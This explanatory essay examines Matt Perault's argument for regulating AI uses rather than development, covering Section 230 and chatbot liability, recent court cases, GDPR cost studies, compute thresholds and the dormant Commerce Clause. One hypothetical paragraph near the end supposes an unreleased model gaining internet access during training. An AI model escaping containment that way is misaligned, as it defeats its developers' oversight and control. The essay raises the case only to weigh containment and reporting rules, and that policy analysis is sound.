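# Matt Perault's case for regulating AI uses rather than AI development

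## Perault's career and his 2023 essay on chatbot liability

Matt Perault, head of artificial intelligence policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that American law should punish people and companies that use AI to do harm, and should mostly leave alone the design, training and release of AI models. He says that Congress should write the rules where model development needs them, and that many of the AI laws states have passed exceed what the Constitution allows.

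Perault makes this case as an advocate for the investment firm a16z, which he joined in November 2024. According to a16z, he oversees its AI policy strategy and helps its portfolio companies deal with AI policy. The firm campaigns for what it calls Little Tech, meaning startups and small developers. Several of the concerns he brought to the firm appear in his February 2023 essay on who should be legally liable for what a chatbot writes.

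Perault trained as a lawyer at Harvard, clerked for the federal district court in Washington and worked as counsel to the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the 2008 bank bailout. At Facebook he became head of global policy development and planned the company's positions on competition, law enforcement and human rights. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography, *Matt Perault*, he also oversaw public policy for WhatsApp, the virtual reality business Oculus and Facebook's AI research arm. He then led a science and technology policy center at Duke University before moving to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) to direct its Center on Technology Policy. While at UNC he also consulted on technology policy at the firm Open Water Strategies.

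Technology companies paid for much of the UNC center's work. UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Zoom among the funders, along with a Cisco research fund and the Knight, Charles Koch and Tides foundations. The center's page *About the Center on Technology Policy* said its policy was to refuse money tied to promised positions and to disclose its donors. Google and Microsoft had a stake in chatbot liability, the subject of Perault's 2023 essay. His reading of the law went against their interests, but the remedy he proposed would have helped them.

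One of the center's reports contains an early form of Perault's later thesis. Perault and his colleague J. Scott Babwah Brennen reviewed academic research on generative AI in political advertising and found little evidence that political ads, or single pieces of online misinformation, change many minds. They were more worried about AI-made ads amplifying bias, and about small local races, where voters know less about the candidates and there is less press coverage. In their summary of the report, *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI* (2023), they advised lawmakers to "target electoral harms, not technologies". They argued that it makes little difference whether a deceptive picture came from an AI model or from Photoshop, so they recommended laws against voter suppression and more money for civil rights enforcement. They saw little evidence that watermarks or disclaimers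 would work.

### Why a chatbot fails the test for immunity

The Photoshop comparison works when a person uses software to make a deceptive ad, but less well when someone asks a chatbot an innocent question and gets a libelous answer. Congress settled a similar problem for websites in 1996 with Section 230, under which the victim of a user's illegal post can sue the user but generally not the site. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023), Perault asked whether the same protection covers text that a large language model writes. He published the essay in *Lawfare*, a national security and law publication, and a version later appeared in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*.

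Section 230 blocks a lawsuit only if the case meets three conditions. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", such as a website or search engine. The plaintiff must be trying to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker. And the claim must rest on content that came from another "information content provider".

The last question is difficult for chatbot companies. Congress defined an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. Perault's argument depends on the words "in part", because they mean a company can lose its immunity without being the sole author. Courts had already denied protection to a site that supplied "pre-populated answers" for its users. If a language model drafts a text at a user's request, or writes its own summary of search results, Perault found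 it hard to imagine a court deciding that the model played no part in developing the content. Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets, and most Google results in early 2023 pointed to existing pages.

Perault's conclusion is more qualified than his title. He wrote that whether immunity applies depends on the facts of each product, and that the same model could lose immunity in one use and keep it in another. A company that used a language model only to rank search results, or to choose which passage of a web page to highlight, might still qualify, because the text displayed would be someone else's. Justice Neil Gorsuch lent Perault some support when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about recommendation algorithms, in the week the essay appeared. Gorsuch remarked that an AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting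 content" and so falls outside the protection.

### What he feared, and the shield he wanted instead

Perault thought liability had some benefits, since a company that must pay for bomb-making instructions or racist abuse has a reason to engineer them out. But any user can produce the evidence for a lawsuit by typing a prompt, and he expected companies to respond by keeping models out of some products, restricting access to users they had vetted, and blocking lawful speech along with the unlawful. Section 230 also let internet firms offer one product nationwide. Without it, he warned, chatbot companies would face a "compliance minefield" and might alter their chatbots state by state or leave some states. This was an early form of his objection to differing state rules. He also expected fewer startups, because Google and Microsoft can afford the lawyers and a startup often cannot. He quantified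 none of these effects, and asked academics and technology experts to measure the drawbacks.

He then considered ways Congress might change the law. It could delete "in part" from Section 230's definition of an information content provider, so that only someone responsible "in whole" for content would count as its provider. A chatbot company could then point to the user's prompt and argue that it was not the sole author. But the deletion would widen immunity for every platform, including social media. Congress could instead add an exception to Section 230 stating that a language model answering a query is not an information content provider. That would not change immunity for the rest of the internet, but Perault thought it gave chatbot companies too much protection, since the law should still give them a reason to avoid producing illegal content.

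Perault preferred a separate statute, outside Section 230, that would give language models narrow immunity for two years. Companies would remain liable in some cases, such as when they were actively involved in violations of federal criminal law. They could share data with researchers under legal protection, and government-funded committees of technologists, academics and community groups would study what the models produced and recommend permanent rules. He doubted that Congress would pass any of this, and wrote that courts would most likely set the rules while Congress did nothing.

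A year later he and Brennen tried to turn the idea into something a legislature could adopt. *Experimenting with experimentation* (2024) proposed "policy product trials", in which a government tests a new rule and a new product together for a limited time. In the trial for generative AI, a company would receive protection modeled on Section 230 for answers to users' prompts, unless a plaintiff could show that the company was "solely responsible" for the content. Their example of sole responsibility was a model hallucinating a defamatory claim that nobody had given it. This is close to the "in whole" amendment, but would apply only to companies that agree to an audit. Brennen and Perault admitted that the distinction might be too fine to apply in practice. The exception would fail if companies still feared being sued.

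Perault and Brennen published a model state bill alongside it, in *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*. A company would pay $1,000 to apply, describe the likely harms and its plans to reduce them, and then test its product for 12 months, with a possible extension of 12 more. An 11-member committee would review the results, and the whole program would end after four years. The "solely responsible" exception appears only in the bill's statement of purpose. The operative clause is much broader than publisher immunity, because it grants relief from enforcement under the state's consumer protection, privacy and antitrust laws as well as its publisher liability law. But the company would have to warn customers that it was not otherwise immune from civil liability for damage its product caused, so it is unclear how far the bill would have stopped the private lawsuits that worried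 Perault. The bill also could not protect a company from the laws of the other 49 states.

### Replies to the essay

Jess Miers, then legal advocacy counsel at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, disagreed with Perault's reading of the law. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, she relied on a ruling about Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. The court denied the site immunity for drop-down menus that allegedly required discriminatory answers, but upheld it for a blank "additional comments" box because the site had not encouraged users to write anything illegal in it. On this reading, a company loses protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Miers argued that ChatGPT resembles the blank box because it produces nothing until a user types. She added that courts had protected Google's automatic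 snippets and autocomplete suggestions, which also rearrange other people's words.

The snippet cases only partly support Miers's argument. A snippet repeats something that a third party put on a page. When a chatbot invents a crime and attaches it to a real person, there may be no such page, and the user who typed the person's name did not supply the accusation. Miers conceded to a reader in the comments that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest". She relied more on the argument that the user is the original creator, which is stronger when the user asks outright for illegal content. Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023), writing in the same journal as Perault, also concluded that Section 230 was likely to apply.

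Miers agreed with Perault about the drawbacks of liability and quoted him at length, but they differed about safeguards. He expected liability to push engineers toward safer products, while she feared that losing Section 230 would discourage companies from building guardrails. Her fear makes most sense for a website, which might escape blame for users' posts by not looking at them. It is harder to see how a company liable for its own model's words would gain by filtering them less. According to Lawfare, the two also debated on a podcast whether ChatGPT's output is third-party content and whether companies like OpenAI should be immune from liability for it.

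Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, accepted Perault's reading of the statute but rejected his remedy. In its reply, *Sorry Sydney*, the group argued that the people who wrote the training data, the model's developer and perhaps the user are at most co-creators of the output, and that a co-creator is responsible "in part". On small companies, it wrote that a national restaurant chain can also defend a food-poisoning suit more easily than a local diner can, and that this is no reason to make it "easier for small businesses to poison people". It added that lawmakers could revisit the question if frivolous suits turned out to hold back good products.

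The restaurant comparison is a fair answer to the point about startups, but a weaker one to Perault's point about speech. Too much caution makes a restaurant's food duller, but it leads a chatbot company to refuse lawful questions, and the people who lose those answers have no claim against anyone. Public Knowledge also had an advantage because it asked for no change in the law. The burden of showing harm therefore fell on Perault, who could offer only predictions.

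Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who drafted Section 230, agreed with Perault's reading of the text. They told Perault and the journalist Quinta Jurecic that they doubted it covers generative AI, in Jurecic, Perault and colleagues' podcast *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI* (2023). Cox was more definite elsewhere, saying that when ChatGPT creates the content, "Section 230 will not be a defense," as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Will Section 230 Protect ChatGPT & Other AI Chatbots from Liability* (2023). Judges interpret the words Congress enacted, so the drafters' views 27 years later may persuade a court but don't bind it.

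Some people have tried to avoid choosing between holding the company liable and holding the user liable by treating the chatbot as its own speaker. The problem, as the law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in 2023, is that immunity for an AI company's libelous output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone" (quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, 2026).

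### Courts and Congress since 2023

Courts barely tested the question for three years. The Supreme Court sent *Gonzalez* back without deciding what Section 230 covers. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had ruled on AI-generated content, and in February 2026 a lawyer wrote in the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to it. The lawyer's firm represents a plaintiff in one such case. Early chatbot suits involved other defenses. In May 2025, a federal judge let a Florida mother sue Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, rejecting the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots (ABC7 News, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, 2025).

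The closest test so far came on March 24, 2026, when Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in Northern California, refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. The plaintiffs were investors who had lost money in a penny-stock scam that they found through ads on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used well-known business figures. They alleged that the scammers had made the ads with Meta's generative AI tools. Seeborg reasoned that if scammers ask for an ad promising huge weekly returns and the tool produces a line about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck", the scammers did not write that line and "it was all Meta".

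On the same day, Seeborg decided a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, the other way. The plaintiffs claimed that Meta's algorithms had pushed fraudulent ads toward likely victims. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* reports that Seeborg found the targeting tools "content neutral" and found that the complaint alleged only facilitation. He dismissed the suit but, according to the law firm Finnegan, allowed the plaintiffs to amend it.

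Perault had drawn nearly the same line in 2023, between drafting text and ranking it. The two rulings are good evidence for his reading, though both came from one trial judge, who had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, think the judge should have treated a generative tool as being as neutral as a targeting tool, because it works identically for honest and dishonest advertisers. This is the same argument as Miers's blank box, and it has the same weakness, because a blank box does not write the sales pitch. They are more convincing about the consequences. A platform that only helps with a fraud is usually liable only if it knew about the fraud, whereas the creator of a false ad can be liable under federal advertising law without proof of intent, so the platform's exposure is larger than losing Section 230 alone would suggest.

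A defendant without Section 230 immunity can still win the lawsuit, however. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the plaintiffs in *Bouck* lost anyway. They had claimed, among other things, that Meta broke California civil rights law by targeting them for their race or national origin. The court rejected that claim because the law forbids excluding people, and the plaintiffs had received the ads.

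A Delaware case matches Perault's hallucination example almost exactly. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams let the suit proceed on July 24, 2026, finding that at this stage it depended on ordinary defamation precedents. If Starbuck's account is right, Google would probably still be liable under the trial shield that Brennen and Perault proposed, because nobody else supplied the accusations.

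Cases in which a user does the harm are harder to classify. A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. These questions of foreseeability and duty would decide much of the case whatever happened to Section 230.

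Perault's forecast about Congress has held up. The one prominent bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023, took the opposite approach to his. It would have denied generative AI companies Section 230 protection altogether, and it did not become law. His forecast about deployment looks weaker. Meta added generative tools to its advertising business and Google replaced Bard with Gemini, although no court had promised either company immunity. But these are the companies he said could bear the risk, so their behavior is little evidence about the startups that never launched. Nobody has produced the measurements he asked for.

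The argument has since moved from what a model writes to what people do with it. A Senate hearing in March 2026 revisited Section 230, and the White House's framework for a national AI standard recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", as the Institute for Security and Technology notes in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*.

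## Punishing harmful uses instead of regulating how models are built

In January 2025, within three months of joining a16z, Perault had argued for a similar division of responsibility in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He urged legislators to regulate what people do with AI models, not how companies build them. Pluribus News reported that he had already told state officials at a conference in New Orleans that they should weigh costs against benefits instead of writing risk-based rules for models.

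Perault argues that existing law already covers most of the harms people fear from AI. Statutes against fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade practices make no exception for someone who uses AI. He adds that a rule about how engineers build a model does not change whether a criminal who misuses it is liable. Following such a rule costs money, and a startup has fewer lawyers and engineers to spare than a large company. He concludes that legislators should focus on enforcement by training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. He would have them pass new laws only where there is evidence of a risk, and only if the benefits exceed the costs, including any harm to competition.

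A development rule might make a crime rarer even if it left the criminal's liability unchanged. Perault therefore also needs to show that development rules prevent little harm. In a mid-2025 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, titled *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, he said it was conceivable that making companies publish safety protocols would prevent very few incidents. He offered no data for this, though Labenz agreed that the protocols were a fairly weak barrier.

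Perault complains that people overlook half of his position. On a16z's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, he said that the slogan "regulate use, do not regulate development" "is interpreted as do not regulate". He said the firm used the slogan before he joined, and he partly blamed timing. When a16z was building its policy staff, other people were proposing licenses, audits and impact assessments, so the firm spent its time opposing them. He wants legislators to state that AI is no defense to an existing claim, to give enforcement agencies more staff and technical training, and to amend old laws that fall short. He told Labenz that a summer in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had taught him how much work it takes to build a case, and that discrimination by an AI system will often not be obvious. But his 2025 essay includes no budget or bill for these proposals.

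The slogan also leaves out Perault's opposition to some rules about use. He opposes a 2024 Colorado law that is at least partly such a rule. It makes companies determine whether they are using AI in a high-risk way and, if so, carry out impact assessments. He preferred an alternative introduced at a special legislative session in 2025, which would have stated that using AI to violate Colorado's anti-discrimination law is illegal. His real objection seems to be to paperwork that companies must complete before anyone has been harmed, whether they build models or only use them.

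### One fraud under two kinds of law

Suppose a scammer uses an app to clone a young man's voice, then calls the man's grandmother to ask for bail money. A startup sells the app, which runs on a voice model that another company trained.

If the law deals only with use, the swindler is guilty of fraud, just as a talented mimic would be. The grandmother recovers her money only if somebody finds him and he still has it. A prosecutor or consumer protection agency could pursue the startup for advertising the app as a way to fool people, or perhaps for continuing to serve a customer it knew to be a criminal. The company that trained the model would usually owe nothing unless it took part in the fraud. Perault does not exempt developers entirely, since he told Labenz that someone who creates harmful software can usually be prosecuted. But he did not say how much a developer would have to know or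 foresee to be liable.

New York's RAISE Act is a development law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), by Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, described the version that the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. A covered developer would have to write a safety protocol, describe its testing in detail and install safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The legislators meant catastrophes, so one stolen bail payment would not count. A broader law could require the developer to test its voice model for impersonation and to block cloning without the speaker's consent. A developer that skipped the test would then answer to a regulator even if nobody had lost money.

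Perault is right that the swindler's liability is the same either way, but the developer's liability is different, and the safeguard might stop some calls that a prosecution could only punish afterward. The drawback is that every covered developer must do the testing, including a small company whose customers only make audiobooks. The swindler could also switch to a foreign model. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, made this point to Perault in a16z's recorded conversation *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, noting that anyone can already get powerful open-source models from abroad. A legislature can have both kinds of law, and a development rule doesn't stop a prosecutor from charging the swindler.

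### Hammers, protocols and medicines

Perault supports his distinction by comparing AI to hammers and early internet protocols. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, he writes, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers do not create a separate regime for making hammers. Congress helped the early internet grow without placing duties on the developers of TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data, or of HTTP, which carries web pages. Instead, the people who built or used websites and applications had to obey the law.

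The hammer is a weaker example than it looks. If the head flies off because of a bad design, the injured customer can sue the manufacturer, so courts already examine how products are made, at least after an accident. A hammer also contributes nothing to what its owner does with it, whereas Perault argued in 2023 that a language model helps create the text it produces, and that its maker might therefore lose immunity. He could reply that a lawsuit over a chatbot's answer concerns use, and that he never objected to such lawsuits. But then the maker is answerable for some uses, and a court will want to know how it trained and tested the model.

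TCP/IP is a published set of rules for passing along any kind of data. Its designers had no practical way to make it block a fraudulent email, whereas a model developer chooses the training data and can train the model to refuse some requests. The comparison works better for the mathematics and basic software that all AI developers share, which is what Perault often describes his opponents as regulating. He told Labenz that development "is just science. It's math." But a rule that requires a company to test a finished model before release doesn't restrict the mathematics.

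Perault's essay opens by claiming that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how they make it. Medicines and aircraft are large exceptions. A drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers. Patients and passengers cannot judge these dangers themselves, and compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for a safe product.

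Perault would have a stronger argument if he said that regulators know what a medicine or an airliner is for, so they can define what counts as passing a test. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no agreed test of safety. Approval in advance can also protect established companies, and Perault says that licensing usually reduces competition. He noted on the a16z podcast that few people were still proposing licenses for AI by then. The RAISE Act required protocols and safeguards from large developers but did not set up an agency to approve each model. The example of medicines therefore shows that governments can regulate products before sale, but not that this bill resembled drug approval.

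### Little Tech and the cost of compliance

The claim about startups comes from a political program that a16z adopted before it hired Perault. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), called bad government policy the "#1 threat to Little Tech". They warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain laws that keep out new competitors. They promised to support politicians who backed startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party or positions on other issues.

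Perault has said that the document helped draw him to the firm because it made him notice that some companies had no one representing them in policy meetings. People would propose one more disclosure, and nobody would ask how a company that wasn't there could manage it. His example is the voluntary AI commitments that a handful of large companies negotiated with the Biden White House, with no one representing their future competitors. Appenzeller told him that a typical AI startup has about seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. Such a company may have to hire someone to write an impact report.

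A fixed cost plausibly hurts a small company more than a large one. To show how much more, Perault and Ramaswamy cited a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that came into force in May 2018. They wrote that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after the law, compared with less than 5 percent for large companies.

The quotation they use matches *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper by the Oxford researchers Chen, Frey and Presidente. The researchers used data on about 700,000 companies with patents in 61 countries. For each industry in each country, they measured companies' exposure to the privacy law by the share of the industry's output that went to the European Union in 2010. They tested whether profits fell more in the exposed industries once enforcement began, after allowing for each company's permanent characteristics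 and for yearly changes in each country's broad sectors.

The researchers found that profits at exposed companies fell by 8 percent on average, and sales by 2 percent. Technology firms with fewer than 500 employees lost about four percentage points more than the average, which gives the 12 percent. Perault and Ramaswamy applied this figure for small technology firms to small companies in general, but across all industries, small companies did only about one point worse than large ones. The estimated loss for large technology firms was not statistically significant, meaning that the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

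The estimates shrank when two of the researchers revised the work for an economics journal. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) counted only sales to consumers. They also left European companies out of the main analysis because Europe's economy affects those companies in many other ways. They found no significant effect across the whole sample. Among technology firms, profits were 2.1 percent lower for those most exposed to European consumers, and the effect faded from 2019. They declined to call the relationship causal. Small firms did about two points worse than large ones when size was measured by employment, but no worse when it was measured by sales. The researchers urged caution about these comparisons because their data overrepresent large and productive companies.

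Perault and Ramaswamy used the older figures 18 months after the revised version appeared. The newer results still somewhat support the claim that small firms suffer more, but the gap is closer to two points than seven and depends on how size is measured. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the literature and found that most studies documented harm to companies, but warned that a suitable control group is hard to find. MIT Sloan describes research attributing a 20 percent rise in the average cost of data to the law. Martin and von Grafenstein judged some of the better-known papers seriously flawed but still concluded that the law had, on balance, hurt innovation in Europe.

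The implications for AI models are less clear. The GDPR is largely a rule about use, since it governs what companies do with personal data, yet it still burdened small firms. It also applies to companies of every size that target European consumers, whereas the American bills on frontier models, the most capable of their time, exempt most small developers. On the other hand, a study of companies that already hold patents cannot count startups that were never founded. In VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, the researchers acknowledged that they had left out the benefits of privacy and recommended modifying the law to help smaller companies.

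Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) have since written in *The Evidence Gap* that judges reviewing state laws rarely have systematic data on costs or benefits. They proposed that companies report their compliance costs voluntarily and anonymously. That would help, although companies that oppose a law have a reason to report high costs.

### Where to draw the line between small and large

Legislators often tell Perault that they never meant to cover startups, and ask him how to exempt them. Many bills apply only to models whose training exceeds a certain cost or a certain amount of compute, meaning the number of calculations used. Perault thinks both are the wrong measure. He would look instead at a company's presence in the market, preferably its revenue, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers.

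Appenzeller objects that any fixed compute threshold is a "time bomb". He said an AI chip could perform about 4 trillion operations a second ten years ago, and a widely used one now performs about 4 quadrillion, a thousand times as many. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* had made a similar complaint about a failed California bill, warning that a threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover far more than the largest developers' models.

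At Appenzeller's figure, one chip running at full speed would need almost 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. If chips improved a thousandfold again over the next decade, one chip would need less than ten months. So Appenzeller is right that a fixed threshold would eventually cover hobbyists, but a legislature has some years to raise it. Perault answers that lawmaking will always lag behind the technology. He adds that he would object even to a perfectly updated threshold, because he wants startups to be able to build frontier models without extra burdens.

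Training cost has other problems. Startups often adapt someone else's open-source model and may have no way of learning what the original developer spent. Perault also pointed out that the New York bill counted a company's total spending toward a $100 million limit without saying over how many years, so every successful startup might eventually cross it. Appenzeller said some startups had spent that much within 12 months, but that a company building a music model might not come close.

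Revenue is easier to measure, but it only partly solves Perault's problem. Appenzeller knew of a company that reached $500 million in annualized revenue, the threshold in California's law, after about 15 months of sales with only tens of employees. Perault called it "still a tiny company" and was unhappy that it would fall into the same category as Google. He conceded that some policymakers would want that, since such a company can afford a lawyer.

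A revenue test would also miss a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and trained a very capable model but has sold nothing. That matters if the threshold is meant to find dangerous models, but Perault mainly wants to find companies that can afford to comply. Appenzeller doubts that size is a good indicator of danger, since a small model trained on one subject can be very good at it. Perault accepted another criticism, sent by several readers, that legislators should replace a bad policy instead of exempting some companies from it. He says a law against harmful use needs few exemptions because small companies should not be free to commit fraud either.

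### Harms too large to punish afterwards

Labenz agreed with Perault about the danger of concentrated power but objected that some harms are so large that punishment comes too late. If a laboratory accident had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, Labenz said, it would make little sense to fine the laboratory after more than ten million deaths. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid a catastrophe of that size.

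Perault replied that society gives researchers wide freedom even to study dangerous viruses, because the same research may help to stop them. He asked how many constraints anyone had placed on biological research since the pandemic, and Labenz could not think of any line of research that had ended. Perault said more than once that he did not know this area of law, and the comparison supports his case less than he supposed. Besides penalizing misuse, the United States regulates the research itself by requiring laboratories to register with the federal government before possessing certain dangerous pathogens, whether or not they ever release one.

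Perault gave a broader answer on the a16z podcast when the host asked whether future breakthroughs might make rules on use insufficient. He said this was conceivable, and that policy should start with existing law but probably not end there. But he defended punishment after the fact as the way "our legal system is designed", and compared prevention to police acting against someone because of a prediction that he may commit a crime. That comparison fails for most safety rules, since an inspector who checks a chemical plant is not accusing its owner of a future crime. Perault's doubt that the proposed paperwork would prevent a disaster is much harder to dismiss, because supporters of the rules have to show both that the danger is real and that the rules work.

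Labenz replied that the rules were meant mainly to keep the public from "flying blind". He feared that companies would keep their strongest models secret and use them for their own research, and he asked whether Perault would at least support making companies disclose what those models can do. Perault said that many such mandates probably violate the First Amendment and tell consumers little of use. He offered a16z's own proposal, *AI Model Facts*, a short fact sheet with details such as the date at which a model's training data end. That would help someone who asks a chatbot about last night's basketball game, but it does not address Labenz's concern about models that companies keep for their own use.

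Suppose an unreleased research model gains access to the internet during training, and the company notices and shuts it down before anyone outside is hurt. There would be no harmful use to punish, and a consumer fact sheet would not have mentioned the model. A development law could require secure containment or a prompt report to a regulator. Perault could answer that the company stopped the work without waiting for a victim or a court. But this depends on a company noticing the problem, acting on it and telling the truth about it afterwards. Regulating use leaves a gap here, and Perault has not shown how existing law would fill it.

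Labenz also doubted that rules for frontier developers would crush many startups. He said that when he asks people to name the top AI companies, they list between three and ten. Perault said this reassurance is what he fears most, since a law that assumes only a handful of competitors may help keep the number that small. Computing power and data are already expensive, and he asked why governments should add another obstacle. When Labenz suggested rules that would expire after a few years, Perault compared them to making a runner carry a 20-pound backpack for the first mile. He had been more enthusiastic about temporary measures in 2023, when he proposed a period of immunity for chatbot companies. The comparison also depends on how much the rules would cost developers. Appenzeller says that a few doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, and neither man has estimated how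 much of that a safety protocol would use up.

### Whose interests Little Tech serves

Critics of a16z, including Techdirt and the nonprofit AI watchdog The Midas Project, argue that talk of "Little Tech" serves the interests of a large investor. Their criticism of the firm does not refute Perault's reasoning about fraud or thresholds. But he makes the case as an a16z employee, and the firm's founders define Little Tech to include any technology startup, however much money it has raised.

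Perault acknowledges a16z's financial interest. He told Labenz that if only a few companies can build frontier models, a16z cannot invest in startups that might grow to compete with them. His defense is that the firm's funds last ten years, so it would lose money if AI boomed for a year and then collapsed because products had hurt people. This gives the firm a reason to oppose scams and unsafe products that would drive customers away, but a weaker reason to worry about harm to people who are not customers, or about a small chance of a disaster, because investors can lose no more than they put in.

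Perault has also answered the charge that a16z sides with the large companies it claims to oppose. He said on the a16z podcast that the firm supports them when they agree with it and opposes them when they don't, and he gave the example of licensing, which large companies favored and small ones worried about. Large companies and a16z both want federal law to displace some state AI laws, and Perault says startups would benefit too. On the same podcast, Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, said a16z had donated to Leading the Future, a political action committee that would fight for the industry's position in federal and state politics.

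Even Labenz's interview was connected to the firm, which had recently bought the podcast network that carries his program. Labenz disclosed this and said that he had been under no pressure and that no topic was off limits. He also pressed Perault on the hardest objections.

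## The constitutional argument against state AI laws

Perault also uses his distinction between using AI and building it to decide which government should act. He wants states to punish fraud, discrimination and other misuse within their borders, and Congress to govern the national market in AI models. In September 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy argued that the Constitution partly requires this division, so it is not only a policy that legislators could reject. On their argument, courts could strike down some state laws on model development even if Congress never passed a law on the subject.

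The firm made this claim before Perault joined it. In a letter of August 2, 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, a16z (2024) told the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that it "unlawfully interferes with interstate commerce". Ramaswamy, who signed the letter, called the benefits to California "essentially nil" and objected that the bill would cover developers even if they had no connection with the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court examined the argument.

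### What the dormant Commerce Clause forbids

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred that this also limits states' power to interfere with that commerce, though the text does not expressly say so. Lawyers call this three-part limit the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even where Congress has passed no law.

The least disputed part of the dormant Commerce Clause bars a state from favoring its own businesses over those of other states. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel that Perault hosted, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gave the example of Hawaii, which offered tax breaks only for liquor made from Hawaiian produce. Few AI bills do anything similar, and Perault and Ramaswamy do not rely on this rule.

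They rely mostly on the rule against excessive burdens. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Court struck down an Arizona order requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under the Pike balancing test, a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Mezzina's example was Iowa's ban on 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard in neighboring states. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their cargo into smaller trucks, and the Court did not believe the ban made the roads safer.

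The remaining part is extraterritoriality, a state law's control of conduct wholly outside the state. The Court has used it against states that tied local liquor and beer prices to prices elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy also cite a 2025 appeals court decision against a Minnesota law that controlled what insulin manufacturers charged wholesalers, even in other states, if a Minnesotan eventually bought the drug. They acknowledge that some commentators no longer regard extraterritoriality as a separate test. Perault said in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* that their argument focused on Pike balancing.

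### How the justices voted on pork

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined so tightly that they could not turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' lawsuit and refused to create a nearly automatic rule against state laws with out-of-state effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the decision as narrowing the doctrine.

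Perault and Ramaswamy accept that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) narrowed the doctrine, but they misreport the votes. They write that a majority found the burden on interstate commerce insufficient. According to the decision's official summary, only four justices (Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan) took that view. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who supplied the fifth vote for California, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. She ruled against them because she did not think a court could compare their costs with the benefits Californians wanted. Chief Justice John Roberts and the three justices who joined his partial dissent also found the alleged burden substantial, making a majority of five.

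Perault and Ramaswamy also write that Roberts's group would have struck the law down. According to the Federalist Society, Roberts would have sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid Pike claim. Perault and Ramaswamy say he relied partly on a price increase of 9.2 percent, or $290 million to $348 million in total costs. But the edited opinion in Barnett and Blackman's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) gives 9.2 percent as the producers' estimate of the rise in production costs on the farm, not in the price of pork.

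The correct count helps their case in one respect, because five justices were willing to treat heavy compliance costs as a substantial burden. Mezzina told Perault about this split and added that the rules for interpreting divided decisions might still require lower courts to follow the four justices who disagreed.

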